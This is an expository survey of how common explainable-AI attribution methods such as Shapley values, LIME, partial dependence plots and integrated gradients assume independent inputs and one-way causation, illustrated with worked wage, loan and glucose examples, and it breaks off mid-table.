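# Causal assumptions in explainable-AI methods: independent inputs and one-way causation

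## What feature explanations are and what they take for granted

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops methods for showing people how a machine-learning model arrives at its predictions. The most common method is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its part in a prediction. A loan officer might see from the scores that an applicant's debts weighed more than their income, and a doctor might see that one blood test accounts for most of an estimated risk. These scores are easy to read, but they rest on assumptions about how the inputs relate to one another and to the thing the model predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, write that most XAI methods assume statistically independent inputs, some of them only implicitly. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes the same observation about methods that explain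 single predictions, and adds that independence is often unrealistic.

### Target and output

In supervised learning, a program learns a function f from past cases with known answers. Each case consists of features, which are measured quantities such as age or income, and a target Y, the real-world quantity that the model should predict. The trained model takes the features x of a new case and returns an output f(x), which is a number or a label. Training brings the output close to the target on the past cases, and a good model's output is also close on new ones, but the output and the target remain distinct.

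Suppose a bank wants to predict whether loan applicants will default. The features are income, existing debts and years in the current job. The target is whether the borrower eventually defaults, which nobody will know for years. The output is the model's estimate, such as a default risk of 60%. An applicant who overstates their income on the form lowers the output without changing their chance of repaying. If they lose their job a week after signing, the target may change, but the output does not. So someone who advises a rejected applicant to increase their salary is making two claims, one about the output and one about repayment. Haufe and colleagues point out that people who use XAI to find such advice typically assume that both the output and the target will change.

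A diagnosis example comes from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether he has diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading G follows a simplified equation:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

Here C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, 60 on average. Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for one without, and 15% of patients have the disease. U is random noise. After an average breakfast, the typical glucose reading G is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so a model that takes G and C as inputs can estimate the probability of diabetes. The target is the disease, and the output is the estimated probability. A drug that lowered glucose for one morning would also lower the output, but the patient would still have diabetes.

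### Scores and the Shapley formula

A global attribution method gives an input such as age one score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient or applicant. Local methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The paper traces many of these disagreements to mathematical choices that differ between methods and that users rarely see.

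For tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, the de facto standard is the Shapley value, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026). The idea dates from 1953, when the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In XAI the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction. The calculation needs a value function v, a rule that fixes, for every set S of inputs, what the model would output if only the inputs in S were known. With n inputs in a set N, the score of input j is

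φⱼ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{j} of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input j is added to the inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before j when inputs are added one at a time in a random order. The score is therefore the average change in the prediction when j is added, over all possible orders.

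With two inputs, there are only two orders. Suppose the bank's model gives an average default risk of 0.20 when neither input is known, 0.30 when only income is known, 0.40 when only debt is known, and 0.60 when both are known. The credit is then split between the inputs as follows.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
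| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The two scores add up to 0.40, the gap between this applicant's risk and the average risk. Mathematicians call this property efficiency. The formula has three other properties: symmetry (inputs that always add the same amount receive the same score), the null player property (an input that never changes the value receives zero), and linearity (the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores). Shapley proved that no other formula has all four, a result that *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) cites as key to the method.

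But all four are properties of the value function v, which the analyst has to choose. The bank's model cannot run on income alone, so the analyst has to substitute some value for the missing debt, and researchers disagree about which value to use. Even the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on v, as *Null importance* (2026) explains. An input whose contributions are positive in some sets and negative in others can score zero without being irrelevant.

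### Causal models

Describing what the scores leave out requires a way to write down what causes what. A structural causal model does this with one equation for each variable, describing how the variable arises from its direct causes and noise. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. The glucose equation belongs to such a model, and its graph has arrows from breakfast and diabetes to the reading. The equations have a direction. The glucose equation can be rearranged to put Y alone on the left, but a high reading does not cause diabetes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) makes this point about regression equations in general, noting that information flows both ways along an arrow while causal influence flows only from cause to effect.

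An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. The analyst replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into X, which is why the computer scientist Judea Pearl called the operation graph surgery. Under do(G = 149), the reading no longer depends on the patient, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. A doctor who merely observes a reading of 149 should put the probability much higher.

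Most of what follows relies on three small graphs, which differ in what happens when an analyst holds the middle variable fixed. In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, rain wets the road, and a wet road lengthens braking distances. A driver who already knows how wet the road is learns nothing more about braking distances from hearing that it rained. In a fork, one cause has two effects. In an example from Ambuehl and colleagues, jogging improves fitness and reduces weight, so fit people have more often lost weight. Among people who jog equally much, the association should vanish, unless some other activity, such as cycling, also affects both. An analyst cannot tell a chain from a fork by observation alone, because both produce the same pattern in the data.

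A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Holding it fixed creates an association between those causes that was not there before. Suppose that ability and parental wealth are unrelated in the population, and that a university admits people either for their ability or for their parents' donations. Learning that one of its students has rich parents slightly lowers our estimate of their ability, since the donations may explain the admission. The glucose reading is also a collider. A reading of 129 is typical of a patient with diabetes who ate 10 units of carbohydrate, and equally typical of a patient without diabetes who ate 110. Given that reading, a large breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes, although the breakfast neither causes nor prevents the disease. When Martin and Haufe computed conventional Shapley values for data of this kind, large breakfasts received negative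 scores.

### Seeing a value and setting it

The observational expectation, E[Y | X = x], is the expected value of the target Y among cases where X happens to equal x. The interventional expectation, E[Y | do(X = x)], is the expected value of Y after someone sets X to x. A model that fits its data well approximates an observational expectation, but anyone who wants to act on an input needs an interventional one.

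*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains about the smallest example in which observing a variable and intervening on it give different results. A variable U equals 1 with probability p, and both X and Y copy it. For example, U could be a power cut, X a dark kitchen and Y a dark hallway, in a house where the lights are otherwise always on. If the kitchen is found dark, the hallway must be dark too, so Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. But switching off the kitchen light doesn't affect the hallway, so Pr(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p, which is close to 0 if power cuts are rare.

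Most real cases are less stark. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) gives the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not, so the employment rate of participants reflects both the training and their motivation. Assigning places by lottery would stop motivation from affecting enrolment, and the difference in employment between participants and non-participants would then equal the effect of the training. When X causes Y and nothing else links them, seeing X and setting X give the same prediction for Y, even without a lottery.

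Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to one particular person if something had been different. In another example from Wang and colleagues, someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads is as good a general policy as guessing tails, but on this flip, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Counterfactual questions about a model's output are easy to answer, because an analyst can change one input and run the model again. To answer them about the target, the analyst would need the equations that produce it in the world and the noise that applied to that person.

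### Four statements about inputs

Talk of an "important" input tends to blur four statements.

- (a) The inputs are statistically independent: the value of one carries no information about the others.
- (b) No input causally affects another.
- (c) The inputs cause the target, and nothing runs back from the target to the inputs.
- (d) The inputs cause the output.

Only (d) is true of every model by construction. The program computes f(x) from x, so anything that affects the output must do so through the inputs, though f may ignore some of them. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this precise by separating a person's real features from the values entered into the program. The two normally match, but an entered value can change while the person stays the same, much as with the applicant whose income was inflated. Analyzing such changes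 requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs cause the output. The calculation is the same even if the real features cause one another or are effects of the target.

Changing the real feature can also change other inputs, contrary to (b). A raise in salary, for example, may allow an applicant to pay off a debt, so the salary affects the model's output both directly and through the lower debt. An attribution score describes the effect of such a real-world change only under assumptions about how the data arose. In Sarpong and Commey's view, studies rarely state those assumptions, and real data satisfy them even more rarely.

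If one input affects another, the two will almost always be statistically dependent, barring an exact cancellation. But inputs can also be dependent when neither affects the other. Suppose a model's only inputs are an applicant's savings and the length of their credit history. Both tend to grow with age, a hidden common cause, so (a) is false, but (b) can still be true because neither input has to affect the other. Data collection can also make inputs dependent, as in the university example. A bank sees repayment only for people to whom it lent. If it lent to people with either a high income or good collateral, income and collateral will be related among its borrowers even if they are unrelated among applicants.

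Dependence of this sort is enough to make observing an input and setting it give different expectations for the target, even when every input does cause the target. Janzing and colleagues show this with three inputs that share a hidden cause Z and have no arrows between them, but two inputs are enough for a worked example. Let Z be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, let X₁ and X₂ both copy it, and let Y = X₁ + X₂. If we observe X₁ = 1, then X₂ must also be 1, so E[Y | X₁ = 1] = 2. Setting X₁ to 1 leaves X₂ at its average of 0.5, so E[Y | do(X₁ = 1)] = 1.5. The difference of 0.5 comes from X₂. In general, the observational expectation weights the values of the other inputs by their distribution when X₁ = x₁, p(x₂ | x₁), while the interventional expectation weights them by their overall distribution, p(x₂).

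Statement (c) is about the world outside the computer. It is false for an input that is unrelated to the target, such as the breakfast. Even when the input and target are associated, it can be false in three ways.

The target may cause the input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) named this anticausal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* and observed that it is found throughout machine learning. In their example, a program reads handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image, so the label causes the pixels. Diagnosis from symptoms or blood values is also anticausal.

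A feature may predict an outcome because a third variable causes both. Even if the job training were worthless, enrolment would still predict employment, because motivated people are more likely both to enrol and to find work. Schölkopf and colleagues give another example: the number of storks may help to predict the human birth rate, presumably because some other factor is related to both, but breeding storks would not raise the birth rate.

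Predictions may also affect later data. Researchers call this performativity, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) defines as a causal influence of predictions on their target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast can make itself false, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam, or make itself true. A bank that charges risky applicants more interest makes it harder for them to repay. Their defaults then enter their credit histories, which are inputs the next time they apply, and the bank retrains its model on the updated data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle of prediction, altered environment and retraining as common wherever predictions concern people. A causal graph can represent the cycle if each variable has a date, so that this year's output affects this year's target, which affects next year's inputs.

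These failures don't necessarily make a model inaccurate. Storks, symptoms and credit histories can be good predictors, and a score can correctly describe how the model's output depends on them. The mistake is to treat a score about the output, as in (d), as if it were about the target, as in (c).

### Four views of what an explanation should do

Researchers disagree about remedies partly because they disagree about which question an explanation should answer. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts the questions people bring to XAI by subject. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world that produced the data, a question about feature weights is about the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision. Researchers have defended four main views of what an explanation should do.

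One approach is to explain the model alone. Janzing and colleagues take this position, which relies only on (d) and lets an analyst change each input separately, however it is related to the others. A second approach is to use only data that occur in reality, so that inputs that go together there also go together in the explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes the tension between these two aims as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". A third approach adds a causal graph, so that a change in one input carries over to the inputs it affects. Karimi goes furthest, arguing that researchers cannot answer XAI's questions without a causal model. Finally, Haufe and colleagues hold that an explanation should credit only inputs that have a statistical association with the target, which would give the breakfast a score of zero.

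## Where the common methods ignore links between inputs

Most explanation methods change part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. An analyst who changes one input must also decide what happens to the others. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, call this the fundamental problem of explaining one input at a time, and observe that nearly all methods hold the other inputs at values taken from a dataset. When inputs depend on one another, holding the others fixed this way creates off-distribution inputs, meaning combinations that hardly occur in the data or cannot occur at all.

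A small example makes these combinations easy to spot. Suppose a model predicts hourly wages in dollars from age and years in work:

f = 5 + 0.2·age + 0.5·years

| Person | Age | Years in work | Predicted wage | Actual wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Ben | 35 | 14 | 19 | 18 |
| Carla | 50 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Dev | 60 | 40 | 37 | 38 |

If we also assume that nobody starts work before the age of 16, years in work cannot exceed age minus 16. Six of the 16 possible pairings of the four ages with the four work histories break this rule.

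### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global score, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests. It measures how much worse a model predicts after someone scrambles one column of the data:

1. Compute the model's error on the data.
2. Shuffle the values of input j among the rows, leaving the other inputs and the target in place.
3. Compute the error again.
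4. Subtract the first error from the second. The difference is the importance of input j.

Analysts usually repeat steps 2 to 4 with several shuffles and take the average. In the example, every prediction is off by $1, so the mean absolute error is 1. One possible shuffle of the years in work gives these rows:

| Person | Age | Shuffled years | Predicted wage | Actual wage | Error | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
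| Ana | 20 | 30 | 24 | 11 | 13 | No, she would have started before birth |
| Ben | 35 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 5 | Yes |
| Carla | 50 | 40 | 35 | 29 | 6 | No, she would have started at 10 |
| Dev | 60 | 14 | 24 | 38 | 14 | Yes |

The mean error is now 9.5, which makes the importance of years in work 8.5. Half of the new error comes from the two people who could not exist. On average across all possible shuffles, three in eight rows describe people who could not exist.

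The shuffling in step 2 is meant to break the link between years in work and wages, but it unavoidably also breaks the link between years in work and age, another input.

In this example the impossible rows do little harm, because a linear formula continues in a straight line. A more flexible model could return almost anything for a 20-year-old with 30 years in work. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan raise a similar worry in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) about tests that alter the pixels of an image. The output may drop only because the network saw nothing like the altered image in training. They consider this less of a concern for linear and logistic models.

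### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes as one input moves across its range. For each value x on the horizontal axis, the software gives that value to everyone in the data, leaves their other inputs as they are, and averages the m outputs:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ f(input j set to x, other inputs as in row i)

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows the same calculation before the averaging, with one curve per person.

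At 40 years in work, the wage model returns 29, 32, 35 and 37 for the four ages, so the height of the curve is their average, 33.25. Only Dev is old enough to have worked that long. Two of the four rows are impossible at 30 years, one at 14 years and none at 2 years. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends mostly on people who could not exist, and the plot does not show this.

These methods ignore links between inputs when the software changes one column of the data and leaves the others as they are. According to Loftus and colleagues, a partial dependence plot correctly captures how a model depends on each input if the inputs are independent and the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate term for each input. They also say the plot may make no sense for inputs such as population, GDP and GDP per capita, where the third cannot change while the first two stay fixed.

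Their main example shows what the plot leaves out when one input causes another. In a simulated world, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

If a model has learned the salary equation exactly, its partial dependence curve falls by 1 as income P rises from 0 to 1, because the software keeps funding fixed. But in the simulated world, the same rise in income also raises funding by 2, so the salary goes up by 1.

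### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). The idea is that a complicated model may behave almost linearly close to one case, so a simple model g fitted around that case can serve as its explanation. LIME chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g on altered versions of the case, π is the weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The procedure is as follows:

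1. List the components of the case, such as the words of a document or the patches of an image.
2. Choose at random how many components to keep and which ones, and switch off the rest.
3. Run the original model on the altered case.
4. Give the result a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. After many repetitions, fit a linear model with at most K non-zero coefficients. These coefficients are the explanation.

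Step 2 ignores which components normally go together. For tabular data, LIME instead generates random rows around the case, drawing each column's values separately. Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with a high-school education. LIME might identify education as the main reason, with a coefficient of 0.9 against 0.3 for age. But some of the synthetic customers used to calculate that coefficient are 24-year-olds with doctorates, a combination they consider implausible because education depends on age.

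The weights in step 4 do not solve this, because they measure distance to the case, not to the rest of the data. Suppose LIME is explaining Ana's predicted wage. A 20-year-old with 14 years in work differs from Ana only by 12 years in work. Ben differs from her by the same 12 years and also by 15 years of age. LIME would therefore give the impossible 20-year-old more weight than Ben, who is a real person.

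Ribeiro and colleagues correctly write that they sample "without making any assumptions about f", the model. But their sampling does rely on an assumption about the inputs, which their description of the method does not mention.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed for estimating Shapley values of any model, starts from a definition of the value function v that respects dependence:

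v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the average output over cases that match the known inputs. To find it for Ana's age, an analyst would average over people aged 20, who have all worked for four years or less. Such averages are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee simplify the expression in two steps:

v(S) ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], assuming that the inputs are independent

v(S) ≈ f(x_S, E[X_rest]), assuming also that the model is linear

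The first approximation still averages over the missing inputs, but it draws their values from all cases, not just matching ones. In this report's terms, it replaces conditional Shapley values with marginal ones. Lundberg and Lee describe both assumptions as optional. They also cite four earlier methods that assume independence, including LIME.

In practice, the software takes the missing inputs from a set of background rows. With the four employees as the background, explaining Ana's wage requires the following runs, where ✗ marks an impossible person.

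| Known about Ana | Rows given to the model (age, years) | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (20, 2), (35, 14), (50, 30), (60, 40) | 24 |
| Age | (20, 2), (20, 14) ✗, (20, 30) ✗, (20, 40) ✗ | 19.75 |
| Years in work | (20, 2), (35, 2), (50, 2), (60, 2) | 14.25 |
| Both | (20, 2) | 10 |

In either order, learning Ana's age lowers the output by 4.25 and learning her years in work lowers it by 9.75. Her Shapley values are therefore −4.25 and −9.75, which add up to −14, the gap between her predicted wage and the average. The output when only her years in work are known, 14.25, is also the height of the partial dependence curve at 2 years, because both calculations set everyone's years in work to 2 and average the outputs.

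With the original definition, each input would score −7. Ana is the only person in the data aged 20 and the only one with 2 years in work, so either fact alone identifies her and brings the average output down to 10. Years in work appears twice as important as age, rather than equally important, only because of the step that assumes independence.

The "kernel" in the name refers to a shortcut for the other half of the calculation. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets S. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of them and fits a linear regression, whose coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. In the regression, a set of s inputs out of M receives the weight

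(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, a regression on all the sets returns exactly the Shapley values. The weights depend only on the size of a set, so they contain no assumption about the data. An analyst could keep the regression and still use a value function that respects dependence.

*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) contrasts the popular shap package, which mainly estimates marginal Shapley values that ignore links between inputs, with shapr, which accounts for these links by estimating conditional values and can be slower as a result. Sarpong and Commey describe TreeSHAP, a separate algorithm for models built from decision trees, as offering a choice between a marginal version and one that approximates conditional averages from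 the splits in the trees.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the 2017 derivation. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) accepts the conditional definition and tries to estimate it more accurately, while Janzing and colleagues argue that the quantity presented as an approximation is the right one to use.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues developed for neural networks, compares a case x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information. For images the baseline may be a black picture. The score of input i is

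IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. At each point, the partial derivative measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in input i alone. The software averages these derivatives, usually over 20 to 300 points, and multiplies the average by the total change in input i to get that input's score. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

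The straight line can pass through impossible cases. Suppose Dev is 60 with 40 years in work, and the baseline is zero for both inputs. Halfway along the line, the model receives a 30-year-old with 20 years in work, who would have started work at age 10. Only the last 20% of the path contains people who could exist. Sarpong and Commey explain that on a stretch outside the data, the model extrapolates and training does not constrain its gradients. A baseline at the average age and years in work would keep Dev's path among possible people, but an average can also be unrealistic, as with the mean of a large collection of photographs, which is a uniform grey image.

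Moving all inputs together can also be an advantage. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁·x₂, with the case at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). If the two inputs are always equal in the data, the straight path keeps them equal at every point, whereas a Shapley calculation with the same baseline has to evaluate (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Sundararajan and colleagues make a related point in favour of their own method. A Shapley calculation mixes values from the case and the baseline, some mixtures may be very different from anything in the training data, and they suspect that this could distort the scores.

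But integrated gradients also separates the inputs when it takes partial derivatives, whatever path it follows. Even if the two inputs always rise together along the path, each derivative describes what would happen if one rose slightly and the other stayed fixed.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line partly for its symmetry. It is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have the same values and play the same role in the model. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths satisfy the method's other axioms. All paths between the same two endpoints give the same total, but they can divide it differently among the inputs.

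### Nearest counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received a different output, for example "with $5,000 more income, the model would have approved your loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions. A common way to find one is to search for the case x′ that has the desired output and minimises a distance such as

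d(x, x′) = Σₖ wₖ · |xₖ − x′ₖ|

The weight wₖ is how much a one-unit change in input k adds to the distance, and it is often set according to how much that input varies in the data. The distance is the sum of each input's separate contribution, with no term for changes that always or never occur together.

Suppose a lender requires a predicted wage of at least $15, and Ana, at $10, is rejected. If a year of age and a year in work both cost 1, there are three candidates:

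| Change | New age | New years in work | Distance | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in work only | 20 | 12 | 10 | No |
| Age only | 45 | 2 | 25 | Yes |
| Both rise together | 27.1 | 9.1 | 14.3 | Yes |

The search returns the first row, a 20-year-old who has worked since the age of 8. The third row shows what would happen if Ana stayed in work for about seven years, but the distance counts each of those years twice, once as age and once as work experience. Such calculations matter most when a person treats the counterfactual as advice, because they need to be able to follow it.

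In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) state that their definitions assume independent features, so that any one can change while the rest stay the same. They add that causal dependencies are important when people want to reverse a decision, but leave them to future work.

### Causal independence by assumption

Mothilal and colleagues applied a theory of actual causation, which is used to judge whether one particular event caused another. The simplest kind of cause in this theory is the but-for cause, a fact without which the outcome would have been different. Researchers in this tradition have to write down a causal model before they can define an explanation, so their assumptions about the inputs are easier to find than LIME's.

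*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) uses a causal model in which unknown outside factors determine the inputs, and the inputs determine a yes-or-no output. The model has no arrows between inputs, so Biradar and colleagues assume statement (b) from the previous section, that no input causally affects another. They do not assume statement (a), that the inputs are statistically independent, because the inputs may still be correlated through the outside factors.

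They acknowledge that this loses some generality but accept the loss for two reasons. The effects of interventions become easier to compute, and the method applies to many more models, because the real causal links between inputs are usually unknown. The second reason is serious, since people who don't have a causal graph can't use a method that requires one.

However, allowing for correlation in the causal model does not bring it into the calculation. Biradar and colleagues give a set of inputs S the value

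v(S) = max |f(x′) − f(x)|

where the maximum runs over every x′ that agrees with x outside S. The value is 1 if some change to the inputs in S would reverse the decision, and 0 otherwise. In their example, a lender requires a credit score above 700 and a balance above $3,000, and rejects someone with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500. The low balance is the only but-for cause, which seems right. By the same rule, Ana's two years in work are a but-for cause of her rejection, because 12 years would have reversed it, although no 20-year-old could have worked that long.

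Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, distinguish two conditions that most methods treat as one. Variables are causally independent if setting some of them never changes the others. They are "determined by the context" if every combination of their values can arise under some setting of the outside factors. If inputs meet the second condition, shuffling and filling-in cannot produce impossible rows. Age and years in work fail it, because no setting of the outside factors produces a 20-year-old with 30 years in work.

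Chockler and Halpern build on an analysis by Mothilal and colleagues, who tested it on tabular data. They apply both conditions to the pixels of an image and show how assuming causal independence can mislead. Suppose a classifier labels an image "active" if either of two pixels is lit, and the second pixel goes dark whenever the first lights up, even if the second has power. When the first pixel is lit, existing tools would name it as the explanation and never mention the second, because they ignore this link. Chockler and Halpern say that no current approach handles causal links of this kind.

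### Pixels and words

Unlike a value in a table, a single pixel or word seldom means much on its own. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours because they show the same object, and grammar restricts which words can follow one another. Explanation methods nevertheless tend to treat each pixel or word as if it could be changed independently of the others.

Kelly and Chockler (2025) describe the usual set-up for images in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a masking value, such as a fixed colour, replaces it. The output variable records whether the classifier still gives the original label. Kelly and Chockler assume the pixel variables are causally independent, which they call "the de facto approach in all black-box XAI tools".

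The assumption is true of the masks, since covering one pixel does not uncover another. But the classifier was trained on whole photographs, so partly covered images are new to it. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, the classifier labels a photograph of a ladybird "ladybug" even when all but a small group of pixels is masked. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to a young newt, and showing the complete photograph changes it back to "ladybug". A pixel's effect therefore depends on which others are visible. We can't tell from this example how much of this comes from the unnatural look of masked images and how much from the way the classifier combines the parts of any image.

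LIME masks larger patches of similar pixels, which keeps the closest neighbours together. For text, it deletes words. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one message gave weight to "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject, and this exposed a serious flaw in the data. Both words come from "NNTP-Posting-Host", a standard header line that software adds in one piece. LIME can delete either word and keep the other, producing a header that no message contains. The explanation was still useful because the classifier did rely on those words, but the way it divided weight between them is harder to interpret.

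Deleting words is riskier when a model processes them in order, as language models do. Removing "not" from "The payment did not arrive" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. Removing "did" leaves "The payment not arrive", which few people would write. If the output changes in the second case, the cause may be the missing word or the broken grammar, and a single score cannot show which.

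The path used by integrated gradients has a similar problem, although the method doesn't delete words. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a list of zeros as the baseline for text. The points between that baseline and a word's embedding generally don't correspond to any word.

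## The case for breaking the links between inputs

Janzing and colleagues argue that analysts should deliberately vary a model's inputs separately, even when this produces impossible combinations. A wage model, for example, will return a prediction for a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. They compare a trained model to a device whose controls an engineer turns one at a time to learn what each does, even if users always turn two of them together. If they are right, research on better estimates of conditional averages is making explanations worse.

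### Testing a hiring program

The idea is older than SHAP. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes a moving company that uses a program to help choose whom to hire. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the decisions. Which of them the program uses matters legally, because the company could defend selection by strength as a business necessity. To find out, an analyst replaces every woman's gender in the data with a random value and runs the program again. If it approves 20% of women both times, gender had no influence on their approval rate. If the rate rises when the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, lifting ability influenced it. Randomizing one input breaks its link to the other, so the analyst can tell their effects apart.

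Datta and colleagues then trained pairs of classifiers on real data, one with gender as an input and one without. For a logistic regression that predicted income from US census data, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it. Their influence measure fell from 0.036 to exactly 0, as it must by definition, because replacing a value that the model doesn't use cannot change its prediction. The small change in the correlation is more informative. Other inputs acted as proxies for gender, so an auditor who looked only at correlations could not have told the two classifiers apart.

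Replacing one input at a time misses inputs that work together. If a model gives a positive result only for people who are old and have a high income, changing either input alone doesn't change the result for a young person with a low income. This was common in the census data, where no single input had any influence on the classification for more than half of 19,537 people. Datta and colleagues therefore also replaced whole sets of inputs and combined the results with the Shapley formula, which amounts to computing marginal Shapley values.

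### Real features and typed values

Janzing and colleagues supplied the causal argument for this procedure, which builds on their distinction between real features and entered values. Let Rⱼ be the real feature j, such as an applicant's actual income, and let Xⱼ be the value that someone types into the program. Normally

Xⱼ = Rⱼ for every input j

output = f(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Typing a different number into the income field does not change the number in the debt field, no matter how income and debt are related in reality. The graph therefore has no arrows between the typed values.

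Now suppose an analyst fixes the inputs in a set T at the values x_T and leaves the rest alone. The expected output follows in four steps:

1. The intervention do(X_T = x_T) replaces the equation Xⱼ = Rⱼ with a constant for each input in T. Every other equation stays as it was.
2. The output is now f(x_T, X_rest), so E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = Σ f(x_T, x_rest) · p(x_rest | do(X_T = x_T)), where the sum runs over all values of the remaining inputs.
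3. The remaining inputs still copy the real features, and typing cannot change those. Hence p(x_rest | do(X_T = x_T)) = p(x_rest).
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)].

The result is the value function used in marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values would use p(x_rest | X_T = x_T) in step 3, which suits someone who learns the values in T by observing a person. Unlike Lundberg and Lee's derivation, this one never uses the conditional distribution, so it needs no assumption about how the inputs are related. Its only causal premise is that the inputs cause the output.

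*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes marginal values as an intervention in a causal graph without dependencies between features. Janzing and colleagues read this graph as describing only the values typed into the model, for which it is correct. It would be a strong assumption if it described the people themselves.

Step 4 breaks the links between the inputs in T and the rest, but keeps the links among the rest. Some software goes further and draws every missing input separately. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this gives different answers. If f = x₁·x₂ and both inputs are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, the average output is 0.5 in the data but 0.25 when the two are drawn separately. The scores for the case (1, 1) therefore add up to 0.5 when the link is kept and 0.75 when it is broken. The derivation supports only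 0.5. Even so, the analysts in the *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* study rated the fully separate version the clearest.

### Credit for an input that the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues' main example against conditional values is a model that returns its first input and ignores the second:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

The two inputs are always equal in the data, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the two value functions are as follows.

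| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
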